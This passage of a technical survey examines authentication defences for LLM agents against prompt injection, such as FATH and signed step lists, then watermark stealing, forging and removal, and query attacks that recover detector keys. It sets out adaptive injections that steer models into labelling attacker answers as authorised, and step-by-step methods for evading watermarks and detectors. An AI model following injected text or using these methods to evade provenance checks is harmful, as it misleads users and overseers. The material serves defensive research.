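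Two schemes authenticate prompts as an agent works. *A2AS* (2025) attaches a hash to each prompt so that the application can check it before the model reads it. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) also covers the prompts that an agent writes for itself. It links each new prompt to the one it came from and lets new prompts add restrictions but never remove them. If the agent writes a prompt after reading a malicious document, a valid signature shows only where that prompt came from, but the inherited restrictions still limit the damage.

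### One request through FATH

Wang and colleagues' defence, FATH, lets the model answer both the user's instructions and any injected ones. The model must label each answer, and a program keeps only the one labelled as the answer to the user.

In an example based on theirs, a user asks for a summary of a news article, and an attacker has added an instruction to judge whether a film review is positive:

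1. Before calling the model, a program computes five new tags with the HMAC algorithm. The tags in the published examples have eight hexadecimal characters.
2. The program puts one tag around the user's instruction and another around the article. The prompt explains what all five tags are for and includes worked examples with and without an injection.
3. The model reads all of this, reports whether the article contains extra instructions, and puts its reasoning inside the third tag. It must put the summary inside the fourth tag, for authorised answers, and anything else, such as a verdict on the film, inside the fifth.
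4. The program finds the fourth tag in the output, gives the user the text inside it and discards the rest.

Wang and colleagues tested FATH with three kinds of injected task: repeating a web address, answering an unrelated question and classifying a text. They used 100 examples of each. Their adaptive attack imitated the tags with invented ones and told the model to put the injected answer in the authorised section. They also removed parts of FATH to see what each contributed. The ranges below cover the three tasks on GPT-3.5:

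| Version of FATH | Ready-made attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0% | 0% |
| Without the secret tags | 0–1% | 6–18% |
| Without the instructions for labelling answers | 1–6% | 34–56% |

The secret tags helped against the adaptive attack, but the instructions helped more. On Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, the complete defense let through 26% to 34% of adaptive attacks. It did better in a test with simulated tools, where neither Llama-3-8B nor GPT-3.5 carried out any of the 510 injected actions. The quality of ordinary answers fell on both models, from 7.9 to 6.9 out of 10 on GPT-3.5 and from 8.3 to 6.7 on Llama-3-8B, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

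A similar defence uses no secret and still works well against ready-made attacks. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Robustness via Referencing*, 2025) number the lines of the prompt, make the model cite the line containing the instruction it is answering, and keep only the answer to line 1. In their main test on three small models, five ready-made attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, compared with 45–86% without a defence. However, anyone who knows the design can guess the label "line 1", and the test didn't include such attackers.

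### A valid tag on the wrong answer

In FATH, the program computes the HMAC tags before the model writes anything, so they can't depend on the answer. A message authentication code is normally valid only for the text it was computed from, but FATH's authorised tag is valid for whatever the model puts inside it, so plain random strings would work equally well.

An attack on FATH therefore has a success rate of roughly

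Pr(the model answers the injection) × Pr(it uses the authorised tag, given that it answers) + Pr(the attacker guesses the tag)

The cryptography limits only the last term, which is negligible even with eight-character tags. The adaptive attack succeeded about 30% of the time on Llama-3-8B because the model had access to the tag and used it for the attacker, as in DataFlip.

Wang and colleagues thought FATH might work less well on models that are worse at following instructions, which suggests that it should improve as models do. The evidence so far is mixed. Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, found that ready-made attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark never succeeded against FATH on GPT-5-Chat, but succeeded 2.8% of the time on DeepSeek-Chat and 13.9% on GPT-4o-mini.

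Weng and colleagues then wrote attacks that make the model put malicious content inside the genuine authorised tag. One succeeded on GPT-5-Chat in 33% of question-answering cases and 5% of web-address cases. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same attack succeeded in 22% and 42%, respectively. A second attack succeeded in 54% of GPT-5-Chat's question-answering cases. They were promoting a rival system, but the weakness their attacks exploit is plain from FATH's design. A more capable model can also be better at following the attacker's directions about where to put an answer.

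Even if the model is perfectly obedient, an attacker can add a false claim to the article instead of an instruction, and a faithful summary will repeat that claim inside the authorised tag.

Signatures from AI companies have a similar limit. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks so that its servers can confirm their origin when a developer sends them back. A genuine block could still contain reasoning influenced by an injected instruction.

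### Checking the action instead

In Weng and colleagues' own system, Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS), a staff member approves a list of steps before the agent starts. A program then compares each action with that list, so the model doesn't have to recognise a tag.

Each step has a template T that names a tool, fixes some of its inputs and limits others, for example to a list of approved recipients. Starting from the last step, a program joins each template to a hash of the block after it:

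B_i = T_i ‖ H(B_{i+1})

The last block ends in zeros instead of a hash. The staff member signs the hash of the first block together with the number of blocks. If anyone changes a template, its block no longer matches the hash in the block before it, so one signature protects every step and their order.

When the agent runs, the program verifies the signature once. It then checks and releases one template at a time, and carries out a tool call only if it fits the current template. A malicious email can change what the agent proposes but can't add a template. The signing key never enters the prompt, so the model can't leak it or use it for the attacker.

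The clearest test used text that an automated search had optimised to hijack Llama-3-8B. The model still proposed the attacker's tool call in 76% of cases, but the program blocked every one. In another 85 cases, the attacker tried to change details of a legitimate payment, such as its amount and recipient. Without a defence, this worked 52% of the time on DeepSeek-Chat and every time on GPT-4o-mini, but it never worked with NCS.

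On AgentDojo, NCS reduced attack success to zero on three of four models and to 8.3% on GPT-4o-mini. All the remaining successes came from one attack that tried to make the agent mention a particular hotel in its answer. NCS checks tool calls, so it doesn't control what the agent tells the user. It also doesn't stop harmful content in an approved call, such as false figures in a report that goes to the right people. The optimised attacks didn't test this, because they targeted tools that the templates ruled out.

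The protection also makes agents less useful. On 30 simulated office tasks without attacks, the average score fell from 32.8% to 26.9%. Someone also has to know the steps in advance, so Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended work such as research and coding.

Other systems authenticate senders, documents or shopping carts. *aiAuthZ* (2026) verifies who sent each message and applies fixed rules to tool calls. To protect agents that sign documents, *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) records a hash of the intended document before the agent reads any outside text. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes AP2, a Google payment protocol in which the user signs the contents of a shopping cart.

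| System | What the program checks | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | The sender of each message, and rules for tool calls | Impostors and forbidden calls | Permitted calls that do harm in combination |
| NCS | Each call against a signed list of steps | Calls out of order or outside the limits | Written answers, and harmful content in permitted calls |
| Hardware keystore | A document against a hash recorded earlier | Signing a substituted document | Documents that the agent has yet to write |
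| AP2 cart | The user's signature on a purchase | Changes after approval | Purchases that the user approves by mistake |

All four also require the checking program to be secure. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls the software running the agent can bypass its check.

Asking the user to approve each action helps only if the user sees accurate details. *Approve What, Exactly?* points out that one common method of approving requests on a separate device shows details supplied by the requesting system, and the user doesn't sign them. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, three coding agents asked for permission before running an attacker's command, but their explanations repeated the attacker's false claim that a project maintainer had recommended it. AP2 reduces this risk by showing the cart on a trusted screen before the user signs.

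A signature proves that a key delegated authority, but not that the key's owner wanted a particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this remaining problem the intent gap. The gap is widest when someone approves a broad goal and leaves the steps to the agent. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that "verified intent" is a misleading term, since a system can only estimate what a person wanted. A program can check that a payment is under $100 and goes to an approved company, but not that it is the bill the user meant to pay.

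## How can a watermark's key be inferred from watermarked text?

A text watermark keeps its key out of the prompt, as NCS does with its signing key, so an attacker can't get the model to reveal the key. A program uses the key to influence which words the model picks as it writes. That influence affects every answer, so anyone who collects enough answers can learn to imitate it.

Attackers may want to infer a watermark's key so they can forge the watermark and make a company's model seem responsible for a defamatory article, or remove it and pass off generated text as their own.

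### The red-green watermark

Language models write one token at a time, and often several tokens would fit. The red-green watermark, introduced in 2023, makes use of these choices. At each step:

1. A program combines the secret key with the preceding token or tokens, called the context, and uses the result to divide the vocabulary in a way that looks random. A fixed share γ of the tokens becomes green, and the rest become red.
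2. The program adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, which makes those tokens more likely.
3. The model picks a token as usual, and the program makes a new division for the next step.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey". If the two are equally likely and only "grey" is green, then δ = 2, a common setting, raises the probability of "grey" from 50% to 88%.

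The watermark has almost no effect where only one word is right. In another of Anthropic's examples, "Principia" has to be followed by "Mathematica" in the title of Isaac Newton's most famous work. If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 99.9%, it will still pick that word more than 99% of the time when the word is red. Facts, sums and program code therefore carry a weaker watermark than essays.

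The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It recreates the division at each position, counts the green tokens and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. The numerator is how far G exceeds γT, the average number of green tokens in ordinary text of that length. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a difference due to chance.

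With γ = 0.25, an ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. A text of that length with 90 green tokens has a z-score of 40/6.1, or about 6.5, and the probability of such a count by chance is under one in a billion. A detector with a threshold of 4 would flag the text if it had at least 75 green tokens. A shorter text with the same share of green tokens has a lower z-score, which is only 2.9 for 18 green tokens out of 40.

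### How SynthID-Text differs

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. It chooses each token through a tournament instead of raising the scores of favoured tokens. *MirrorMark* (2026) describes the steps. The model first draws a set of candidates according to its usual probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times and a very unlikely one will rarely enter. A tournament with three rounds has eight candidates. In each round, the program uses the key and the context to assign every token a number that looks random. It then pairs up the candidates, and the one with the higher number in each pair advances. The model writes the overall winner.

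The detector recomputes the numbers for the tokens in a text and tests whether they are higher than chance would explain.

Averaged over all possible keys, SynthID-Text's tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. But a provider uses one particular key, and with that key the same words get high numbers each time the same context recurs. Like the red-green watermark, SynthID-Text therefore makes certain words more likely in a given context, and an observer could in principle learn which ones.

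### What the outputs reveal

An attacker compares watermarked text with ordinary text to learn which tokens the watermark favors. This doesn't usually reveal the key itself, because the function that turns the key into those preferences is designed to hide it.

Suppose "grey" follows a certain context 10% of the time in ordinary writing, and the watermark doubles this to 20%. The table shows what an attacker would typically see, and how often ordinary text would produce a count at least as high by chance:

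| Times the context appears | Times "grey" follows it | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% |
| 50 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 200 | Practically zero |

After ten examples, the attacker knows almost nothing. After 100, the attacker can be fairly confident that the key favours "grey" in this context, although an attacker who checks thousands of words at once will still get some wrong.

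A forger can make many mistakes and still pass, because the detector only counts green tokens. By contrast, a forged message authentication code must have every bit of the tag right. In the 200-token example, a forger who knew the green tokens at one position in six, and ignored colour everywhere else, would produce 75 green tokens on average and pass about half the time. Knowing them at one position in four would nearly always be enough.

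The attacker can also learn each context separately, much like guessing a stack canary one byte at a time. What the attacker learns stays useful until the provider changes the key, because new text repeats many of the same contexts.

### How much context to use

A longer context makes the preferences harder to learn, because any particular context appears less often. But it also makes the watermark easier to remove, because each edit affects more tokens. If the division depends on the three preceding tokens, changing one token affects its own colour and the colours of the next three.

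The table below illustrates both effects, assuming a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, an attacker who has collected 24 million tokens of watermarked text, and an editor who changes 20% of the tokens at random. The last column gives the share of tokens that still carry the watermark after the edits.

| Tokens of context | Possible contexts | Average appearances of each | Share still marked |
|---|---|---|---|
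| 0 | 1 | 24 million | 80% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,400 | 64% |
| 2 | 100 million | 0.24 | 51% |
| 3 | 1 trillion | 0.00002 | 41% |

The averages make long contexts look safer than they are, because some phrases are far more common than others. Still, lengthening the context from one token to two makes a very large difference to the attacker and a moderate one to the editor.

Some designs try to both survive edits and resist forgery. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks* proposes a watermark in which several context tokens can each support detection independently, so changing one doesn't destroy the evidence. An earlier design, SelfHash, assigns a number to each of three preceding tokens and the candidate token, then uses the smallest number to divide the vocabulary, so editing one of the other tokens often has no effect. Researchers had recommended SelfHash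 as the best compromise and thought it safe from forgery.

### Stealing a watermark for $42

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that it wasn't. Their attacker knows the design but not the key, and has no access to the detector. The attacker sends 30,000 ordinary prompts to the watermarked model, collects answers of up to 800 tokens, and has another model answer the same prompts to show what unwatermarked text looks like. For each token and context, the attacker computes

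r = frequency in watermarked text / frequency in ordinary text

A ratio r below 1 gets a score of 0, and a ratio of 1 or more gets r/2, up to a maximum of 1. To forge watermarked text, the attacker then generates text with their own model, adding a bonus for high-scoring tokens. To remove a watermark, the attacker paraphrases the text with a program that penalizes those tokens.

Individual three-token contexts are too rare to count reliably, so the attacker also keeps counts for parts of each context. This works especially well on SelfHash, because only the token with the smallest number determines the division. The attacker can therefore pool evidence about a candidate from all the contexts in which the same token has the smallest number. Without these partial counts, average forging success against SelfHash fell from around 80% to below 50%.

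The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices at the time. Jovanović and colleagues reported average success rates of over 80% for both forging and removal. The table shows their results on 100 writing prompts, with a detector set to flag one ordinary text in 1,000. Forgeries counted as successes only if another model rated the writing good enough, and removals only if the paraphrase kept the meaning.

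| Watermark | Forged | Removed by paraphrasing alone | Removed using stolen preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram (no context) | 79% | 11% | 94% |
| KGW-Soft (one token) | 82% | 26% | 85% |
| SelfHash (three tokens and the candidate) | 82% | 2% | 90% |
| Sum (three tokens, all of which matter) | 54% | 79% | 98% |

In the first two columns, the Sum watermark was the hardest to forge and the easiest to remove by paraphrasing, which fits the trade-off between secrecy and robustness. The last column shows that this trade-off doesn't help much once an attacker has learned the preferences. A watermark that resists editing but is easy to learn then resists neither forgery nor removal.

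The preferences also transferred from harmless text to harmful text. In another test, the watermarked model, Llama-2-7B, refused all 100 harmful requests, while the attacker's model refused 4% of them. 83% of the attacker's model's answers both carried SelfHash's watermark and passed the quality check, so a reader who trusted the detector would have attributed them to Llama.

Even with only 1,000 queries, which would have cost less than $2, about 40% of the forgeries against SelfHash succeeded. The tests used small models and did not target any company's live watermark, but they showed that an attacker can forge a watermark at scale without the key or the detector.

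### Forgeries leave traces

A forger can reliably choose green tokens only in contexts that appeared often enough in the collected text. In other contexts, chance determines whether the forger's tokens are green, whereas the genuine program can identify the green tokens in every context. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect these gaps in the forger's knowledge.

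The provider can therefore check whether the green tokens in a text the detector has flagged are concentrated in common phrases. The test measures the correlation between each token's colour and how often the token appears with its context in a large collection of ordinary writing.

Genuine text can also show some correlation because the next word in a very common phrase is often almost fixed, regardless of the watermark. To allow for this, the provider has its model write a new continuation from the first 25 tokens of the suspect text, then compares the correlations in the two texts.

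Gloaguen and colleagues tested two ways of forging. One was the counting method of Jovanović and colleagues. The other was distillation, in which the forger trains a model on watermarked text until it picks up the preferences by itself. The table gives the share of forgeries that the test identified when it wrongly rejected about 1% of genuine texts:

| Forging method | Tokens of context | 500 tokens of text | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
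|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting | 2 | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Counting | 3 | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
| Distillation | 1 | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation | 2 | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The test provides strong evidence against someone who forges in bulk, because the provider can join several texts from the same source to reach 3,000 tokens. It is much less useful for a single defamatory post, because it missed between 38% and 84% of forgeries at 500 tokens, and many posts are shorter than that.

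The forgers in this experiment weren't trying to get past the test. A forger who knew about it might choose fewer green tokens in common phrases to make the colours look more even, but this would also weaken the forgery. Gloaguen and colleagues expect that a forger who learns the preferences adaptively might avoid leaving the same traces, and they don't guarantee that the test will catch future methods.

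### Newer attacks and the watermarks now in use

Later attacks need less information or produce better forgeries. *RLSpoofer* (2026) forges watermarks from relatively few samples, without details of the scheme or access to the detector. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) improves on the counting method by choosing among several kinds of context at each step instead of combining them in fixed proportions.

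A high acceptance rate can still exaggerate the danger. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks under common conditions and found that the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forgeries made with one method, DE-MARK, but only 47% to 64% were both accepted and well written. DE-MARK also needs the model's probabilities for individual tokens, which a provider can withhold.

*Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) contains the most relevant test for deployed systems. They tried forging and removing nine watermarks, using texts from two small models, and reported the strongest attack of each kind. The forgers learned from 200 to 12,000 watermarked texts, depending on the method. "Signal erased" is the share of the detector's ability to tell watermarked from ordinary text that editing removed. Each range covers the two models.

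| Watermark | Forgeries accepted | Signal erased |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram (no context) | 100% | 15–18% |
| KGW-1 (one token) | 90–94% | 37–41% |
| KGW-4 (several tokens) | 5–7% | 80–93% |
| SynthID-Text (several tokens) | 6–9% | 66–68% |
| KeyedLex (grammar of the previous sentence) | 33–56% | 53–60% |

The detectors were set to flag 5% of ordinary texts, so a forging rate of 5% means the attacker had learned nothing useful. On this evidence, SynthID-Text is very hard to forge by learning and fairly easy to remove. KeyedLex, designed by Carmona and colleagues, changes the green list once per sentence and compares each sentence with every list, so it keeps more of its signal after paraphrasing than SynthID-Text does, but forgers succeed against it far more often.

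The result for SynthID-Text isn't settled. Carmona and colleagues' distillation attack used 10,000 texts and succeeded at most 9% of the time, but An, Park and colleagues (2025), in *DITTO*, also trained a model on watermarked text and reported successful forgeries, including against SynthID-Text. The details of the training probably matter, and a determined attacker could collect far more than 10,000 texts from a popular chatbot. The attacker could also choose prompts that make the model reuse the same contexts, which would partly cancel the protection of a long context.

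Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now watermark text. Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI followed in October with its own method, textGrain, which also uses a secret key to influence word choice. Carmona and colleagues tested SynthID-Text as Google released it, because the versions that Anthropic and OpenAI run are not public. Outsiders would also struggle to check a forgery, because most people had no way to test for Claude's watermark in late November (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*).

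OpenAI's own figures show that removal is easy. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026) reports that textGrain's detector found the watermark in about 92% of 400-token passages in one test. Replacing a quarter of the words with synonyms reduced that to 17%.

For the deployed watermarks, keeping the preferences secret mainly prevents forgery, since an attacker can remove the watermark without knowing them. Secrecy matters even more when a watermark carries a message. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) shows how an attacker without the key can change a user's account number encoded in a watermark so that the text points to someone else. Claude's watermark carries no information about the user, so this attack doesn't apply to it.

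### Forging without learning anything

An attacker can also get the provider's program to apply the watermark. Gloaguen and colleagues describe two such attacks. In one, the attacker takes a genuine watermarked text and changes a few words, such as a name or a "not". Nearly all the other tokens keep their colours, so the detector still flags the text. In the other, the attacker queries the watermarked model at every step while writing the forgery.

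A simpler way is to write something false and ask the model to translate it. Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark, because Claude chooses every word. The detector would correctly indicate that Claude had processed the text, but a reader might wrongly conclude that Claude had made the false claim.

These attacks make the system use its secret on the attacker's behalf, which nobody should be able to do. A longer context doesn't prevent them, and the test for learned forgeries doesn't apply to a translation, because its watermark is genuine. Anthropic says only that a watermark shows Claude was likely involved, and that it can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The watermark is still informative when used within that limit.

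### If the key leaks

Someone who has the key no longer needs samples. They can compute the preferences for every context, including ones that never appeared in the samples, and run the detector privately to check their work.

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) compared attackers who had no access to the detector with attackers who could see every token's score under every key. They tested a red-green watermark and Gumbel-max, which, like SynthID-Text, leaves the model's average probabilities unchanged. The detector's threshold allowed one false positive in 1,000.

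| Attack | Gumbel-max, no access | Gumbel-max, full access | Red-green, no access | Red-green, full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 99.9% | 90.1% | 100% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 1.5% | 72.2% | 8.6% | 15.9% |
| Forging by rephrasing | 0% | 20.8% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| Forging by changing 10% of words | 0.2% | 56.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% |

Attackers willing to rephrase a whole text could usually remove the watermark without full access, so having it made little difference to them. But full access made it possible to forge a watermark, which had almost never worked before. With Gumbel-max, changing one word in ten made more than half of a set of human-written answers appear to be model output.

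The forging rates are probably lower than a real attacker could achieve, because these attackers started from an existing text and used a fixed strength. An attacker who has the key can run the provider's watermarking program on another model and produce as much marked text as they like. Gloaguen and colleagues assume that the key hasn't leaked, because their test depends on gaps in the forger's knowledge. If the key has leaked, they say, forged texts are almost indistinguishable from genuine ones.

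The provider can switch to a new key for future text, but it can't mark old text again. The watermark is in the choice of words, so adding a new one would mean rewriting articles, essays and emails that other people have already published, copied and saved. A message authentication code is easier to replace because the sender can compute a new tag without changing the message.

If the provider keeps accepting a leaked key, its detector will also accept new forgeries, but if it retires the key, the detector will no longer recognize genuine text written with it. People who did use the model can also claim that someone forged the watermark. Changing keys regularly reduces the amount of text that any one leak affects.

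A watermark key has to stay secret for as long as anyone wants to check the text it marked, which could be many years, whereas a canary token that an application replaces at every model call has to stay secret for only a few seconds. After a watermark key leaks, a match with the old key is good evidence only for text that can be shown to predate the leak, such as a page in a dated archive.

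## What can an attacker learn by querying the detector?

An attacker who can query a detector can choose each input to learn something specific about the secret key, rather than waiting for useful examples to turn up in collected text. Even a detector that returns only yes or no can reveal its whole key this way.

### The linear case

Many detectors add up evidence and compare the total with a threshold. In the simplest version, the input x and the secret k are both lists of n numbers. An image, for example, is a list of pixel brightnesses. The detector multiplies each number in the input by the matching number in the secret, and adds the results to get a total, written k·x:

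D(k, x) = "detected" if k·x > τ, and "not detected" otherwise

The inputs for which k·x equals the threshold τ form a flat boundary between the two verdicts, and k is perpendicular to it. An attacker who can locate the boundary therefore knows the direction of k. One way to do this starts from any input x₀ that the detector doesn't flag:

1. The attacker raises the first number in x₀ by a large amount, or lowers it if raising it has no effect, until the verdict changes.
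2. The attacker tests the midpoint between the flagged and unflagged inputs, keeps the half in which the verdict changes, and repeats. This is called bisection.
3. After 20 queries, the remaining gap is about a millionth of the original one. The attacker records t₁, the distance from x₀ to the crossing point.
4. The attacker returns to x₀ and does the same for each of the other numbers.

At the crossing point for number i, the total equals the threshold, so k·x₀ + kᵢtᵢ = τ, which gives

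kᵢ = (τ − k·x₀) / tᵢ

The attacker doesn't know τ − k·x₀, but it is the same for every i, so 1/t₁, 1/t₂ and so on are in the same proportions as the numbers in the secret. If k = (3, 4), τ = 10 and the attacker starts from (0, 0), the crossing points are at distances t₁ ≈ 3.33 and t₂ = 2.5. Their reciprocals are 0.3 and 0.4, which are in the ratio 3 to 4.

With n = 1,000 and 20 queries per crossing point, the attack takes about 20,000 queries. Guessing the secret at the same precision would mean choosing among roughly 2^20,000 possibilities. The attack is feasible because the attacker can find each number separately, as with the bytes of a stack canary. No attack could use far fewer queries, since each verdict reveals at most one bit and the secret contains about 20,000 bits.

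The attacker still doesn't know the scale of k but doesn't need it, because multiplying k and τ by the same positive number leaves every verdict unchanged. The attacker now effectively has a private copy of the detector. They can remove a watermark with the smallest possible change by subtracting just enough of the pattern k to bring the total below the threshold. They can also forge a watermark by adding the pattern to any image.

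### Why scores are worse, and why a MAC is safe

If the detector returns the total k·x instead of a verdict, the attacker doesn't need to search for the boundary. Raising the first number in the input by 1 changes the total by k₁. The attacker can recover the whole secret with one query for the starting point and one for each number, so when n = 1,000 they need 1,001 queries instead of 20,000. A rounded score reveals less, but it can still show whether a change helped, so an automated search can gradually improve an attempt.

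A message authentication code gives an attacker no boundary to trace, because valid pairs of message and tag are isolated points and a nearly correct tag gets the same rejection as a random one.

Watermark designers can't copy this directly, because people compress images and edit text, and a watermark that disappeared after one small change would be of little use. The detector therefore has to accept a region of inputs around each marked one, and the edge of that region depends on the key.

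### Sensitivity attacks on image watermarks

Researchers worked out this kind of attack in the late 1990s for watermarks in images. The secret was a faint pattern that the owner had added to the picture, and the attacker could query a yes-or-no detector without limit. Such access was a realistic worry because, for example, anyone who buys a disc player that blocks marked copies has a detector at home.

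In *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images* (1998), Linnartz and van Dijk studied how much a detector's repeated verdicts leak. In the same period, Kalker and colleagues estimated a secret pattern from a detector's behaviour, according to *VOW* (2026), which proposes a private way to check text for watermarks. In *Joint Detection-Estimation Games for Sensitivity Analysis Attacks*, El Choubassi and Moulin later calculated a limit on how precisely an attacker can estimate the pattern from a given set of observations. A designer can use such a limit to compare detectors without thinking of every attack.

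The attacks also became more efficient. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) proved that one of Kalker's algorithms converges on the right answer, then presented a direct method that needs at most about n + 1 steps. This method works on several kinds of detector, including some more complicated than the linear one above. Westfeld reports that a specialised sensitivity attack was among the successful approaches in the first BOWS contest, which invited people worldwide to erase a watermark while keeping the images as good as possible.

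Modern image watermarks use neural networks, whose boundaries are curved. But a small enough piece of a curved boundary is nearly flat, so an attacker can estimate its direction near one image, move a little and estimate again. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) compares neural watermarks with an older design. For attackers who see only yes-or-no answers, it uses an attack of this type called CGBA, which it describes as currently the most efficient attack on detectors that are close to linear over short distances.

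### KIDS and other keyed intrusion detectors

KIDS, introduced in 2010, was a network anomaly detector with a secret key. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything unusual, so an attacker who knows the model can disguise an attack as normal traffic. KIDS tried to prevent this by splitting each request into words at a secret set of characters, which served as the key, and learning which words were normal. An attacker without the key wouldn't know how a request would be split.

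An attacker who can send requests and see how KIDS responds can recover the key with few queries. The key determines which characters KIDS treats as separators between words, so the attacker can test one character at a time by placing it between two familiar words. If the character is a separator, KIDS finds two familiar words; otherwise, it finds one long, unfamiliar word and rates the request as more suspicious. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 2^256 possible sets of separators but only about 256 characters to test. If KIDS returns only a verdict, the attacker first needs a request close enough to the threshold that a single unfamiliar word changes the result.

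Anagram, another anomaly detector, had a similar problem. Its secret was a random mask that controlled how it processed each data packet. *Randomized anagram revisited* showed that an attacker who can send chosen inputs for a short time can recover the mask. Knowing the mask makes evasion easier than if the detector had used no randomisation at all.

### Trapdoors in image classifiers

Keyed detectors also appeared in defenses against adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong label. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) proposed that the defender train the classifier to respond to a secret pattern, called a trapdoor, as a deliberate weakness. An attacker searching for a way to mislead the classifier should find this easy route first.

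The defender records the internal activity that the trapdoor produces, called its signature S, and compares it with the activity e(x) that a new image x produces. The detector flags the image if

cos(e(x), S) > φ

where cos measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and φ is a threshold. The secrets are the trapdoor and its signature. Like a watermark detector, this check has a gradual boundary.

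Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, tested the basic version using an implementation that Shan and colleagues had given him. The detection rate fell to 0%, with no larger changes to the images than before. The detector's AUC, the chance that it gives a random attack a higher score than a random clean image, fell to 0.02, where guessing would give 0.5. The detector therefore almost always scored an attack as less suspicious than a clean image. Carlini published a 2.5-hour recording of the process.

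Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and checking more layers of the network, which stopped this attack. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) then attacked a version that ignores a random selection of neurons when it makes and compares signatures. Its attack alternates between misleading the classifier and evading the detector, choosing changes that advance one goal without undoing the other. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the resulting images got past their detector.

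Both attackers had the trained model, which gave them far more information than the detector's verdicts alone would. The results are strong evidence that trapdoors fail against an attacker who can inspect the model, but they don't show how many queries an attacker without that access would need.

### The Hardt and Woodruff theorem

For one large family of algorithms, a theorem proves that every design fails after enough queries. KIDS and the first trapdoor detector might have failed simply because they were poorly designed, so their failures alone don't establish such a limit.

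A linear sketch compresses a long list of n numbers into r weighted sums, using weights that are usually random and hidden. Programs use sketches to estimate properties of data too large to store. A common example is the Euclidean norm, √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), which measures the list's overall size. With well-chosen random weights, the estimate is very likely to be accurate for any one input, as long as the input doesn't depend on the weights.

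*How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) proves that this condition is essential. Someone who chooses inputs based on earlier answers can find ones on which the sketch is badly wrong, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

Bad inputs must exist because r sums can't determine n numbers when r is smaller than n. If n is 1,000,000 and r is 1,000, there are at least 999,000 independent directions in which the input can change without affecting any of the sums. Moving a small input far enough in one of these directions makes it huge but leaves its sketch unchanged, so any estimate from the sketch will be wrong for at least one of the two inputs. The attacker doesn't know these directions at first. But a correct answer about an input's size shows roughly how much that input affects the sums, and the attacker can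 combine the inputs that affect them least.

Making the sketch larger hardly helps. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026), a survey, gives a version of the theorem for estimates of the squared norm that may be wrong by a factor of up to B, for any B above 2. The attack works on any sketch with at most

r = n − O(log(nB))

sums, so even a sketch almost as long as the input fails. The attacker needs at most r rounds of queries, and can choose all the queries within a round in advance. Hardt and Woodruff's result also holds however much computing time the program spends on each answer.

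*No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier* (2026) shows that an attacker can make a norm-estimating sketch of k sums fail with on the order of k² queries, whatever method the program uses to turn the sums into answers. Known techniques can protect a sketch for a number of queries that also grows with k², so there is little room for improvement. Ignoring constant factors, a sketch of 1,000 sums becomes unreliable after about a million adaptive queries. The same failure can happen without an attacker if a larger program uses the sketch's answers to choose its next queries.

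The theorem shows that hiding random weights and processing the sums more cleverly can't keep a linear sketch accurate indefinitely. But it is about estimating the size of an input, so it doesn't directly determine how many verdicts a particular watermark detector can give. It also doesn't apply to message authentication codes, which aren't linear.

### What verdicts reveal about text watermarks

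A red-green watermark's detector is linear too, since it counts green tokens. But words are discrete, so an attacker can't try a midpoint between two words as they could between two brightness levels.

The attacker can instead use a text that is just over the threshold, so that losing one green word would change the verdict. Replacing a green word then reveals the new word's colour, as long as the replacement doesn't disturb the colours around it. If a quarter of words are green, finding a green one takes about four tries on average. Writing 200 words that are all green would therefore take around 800 queries, plus some to prepare the text. *VOW* includes an attack that works this way, for detection services that let an attacker infer the exact colour of each pair.

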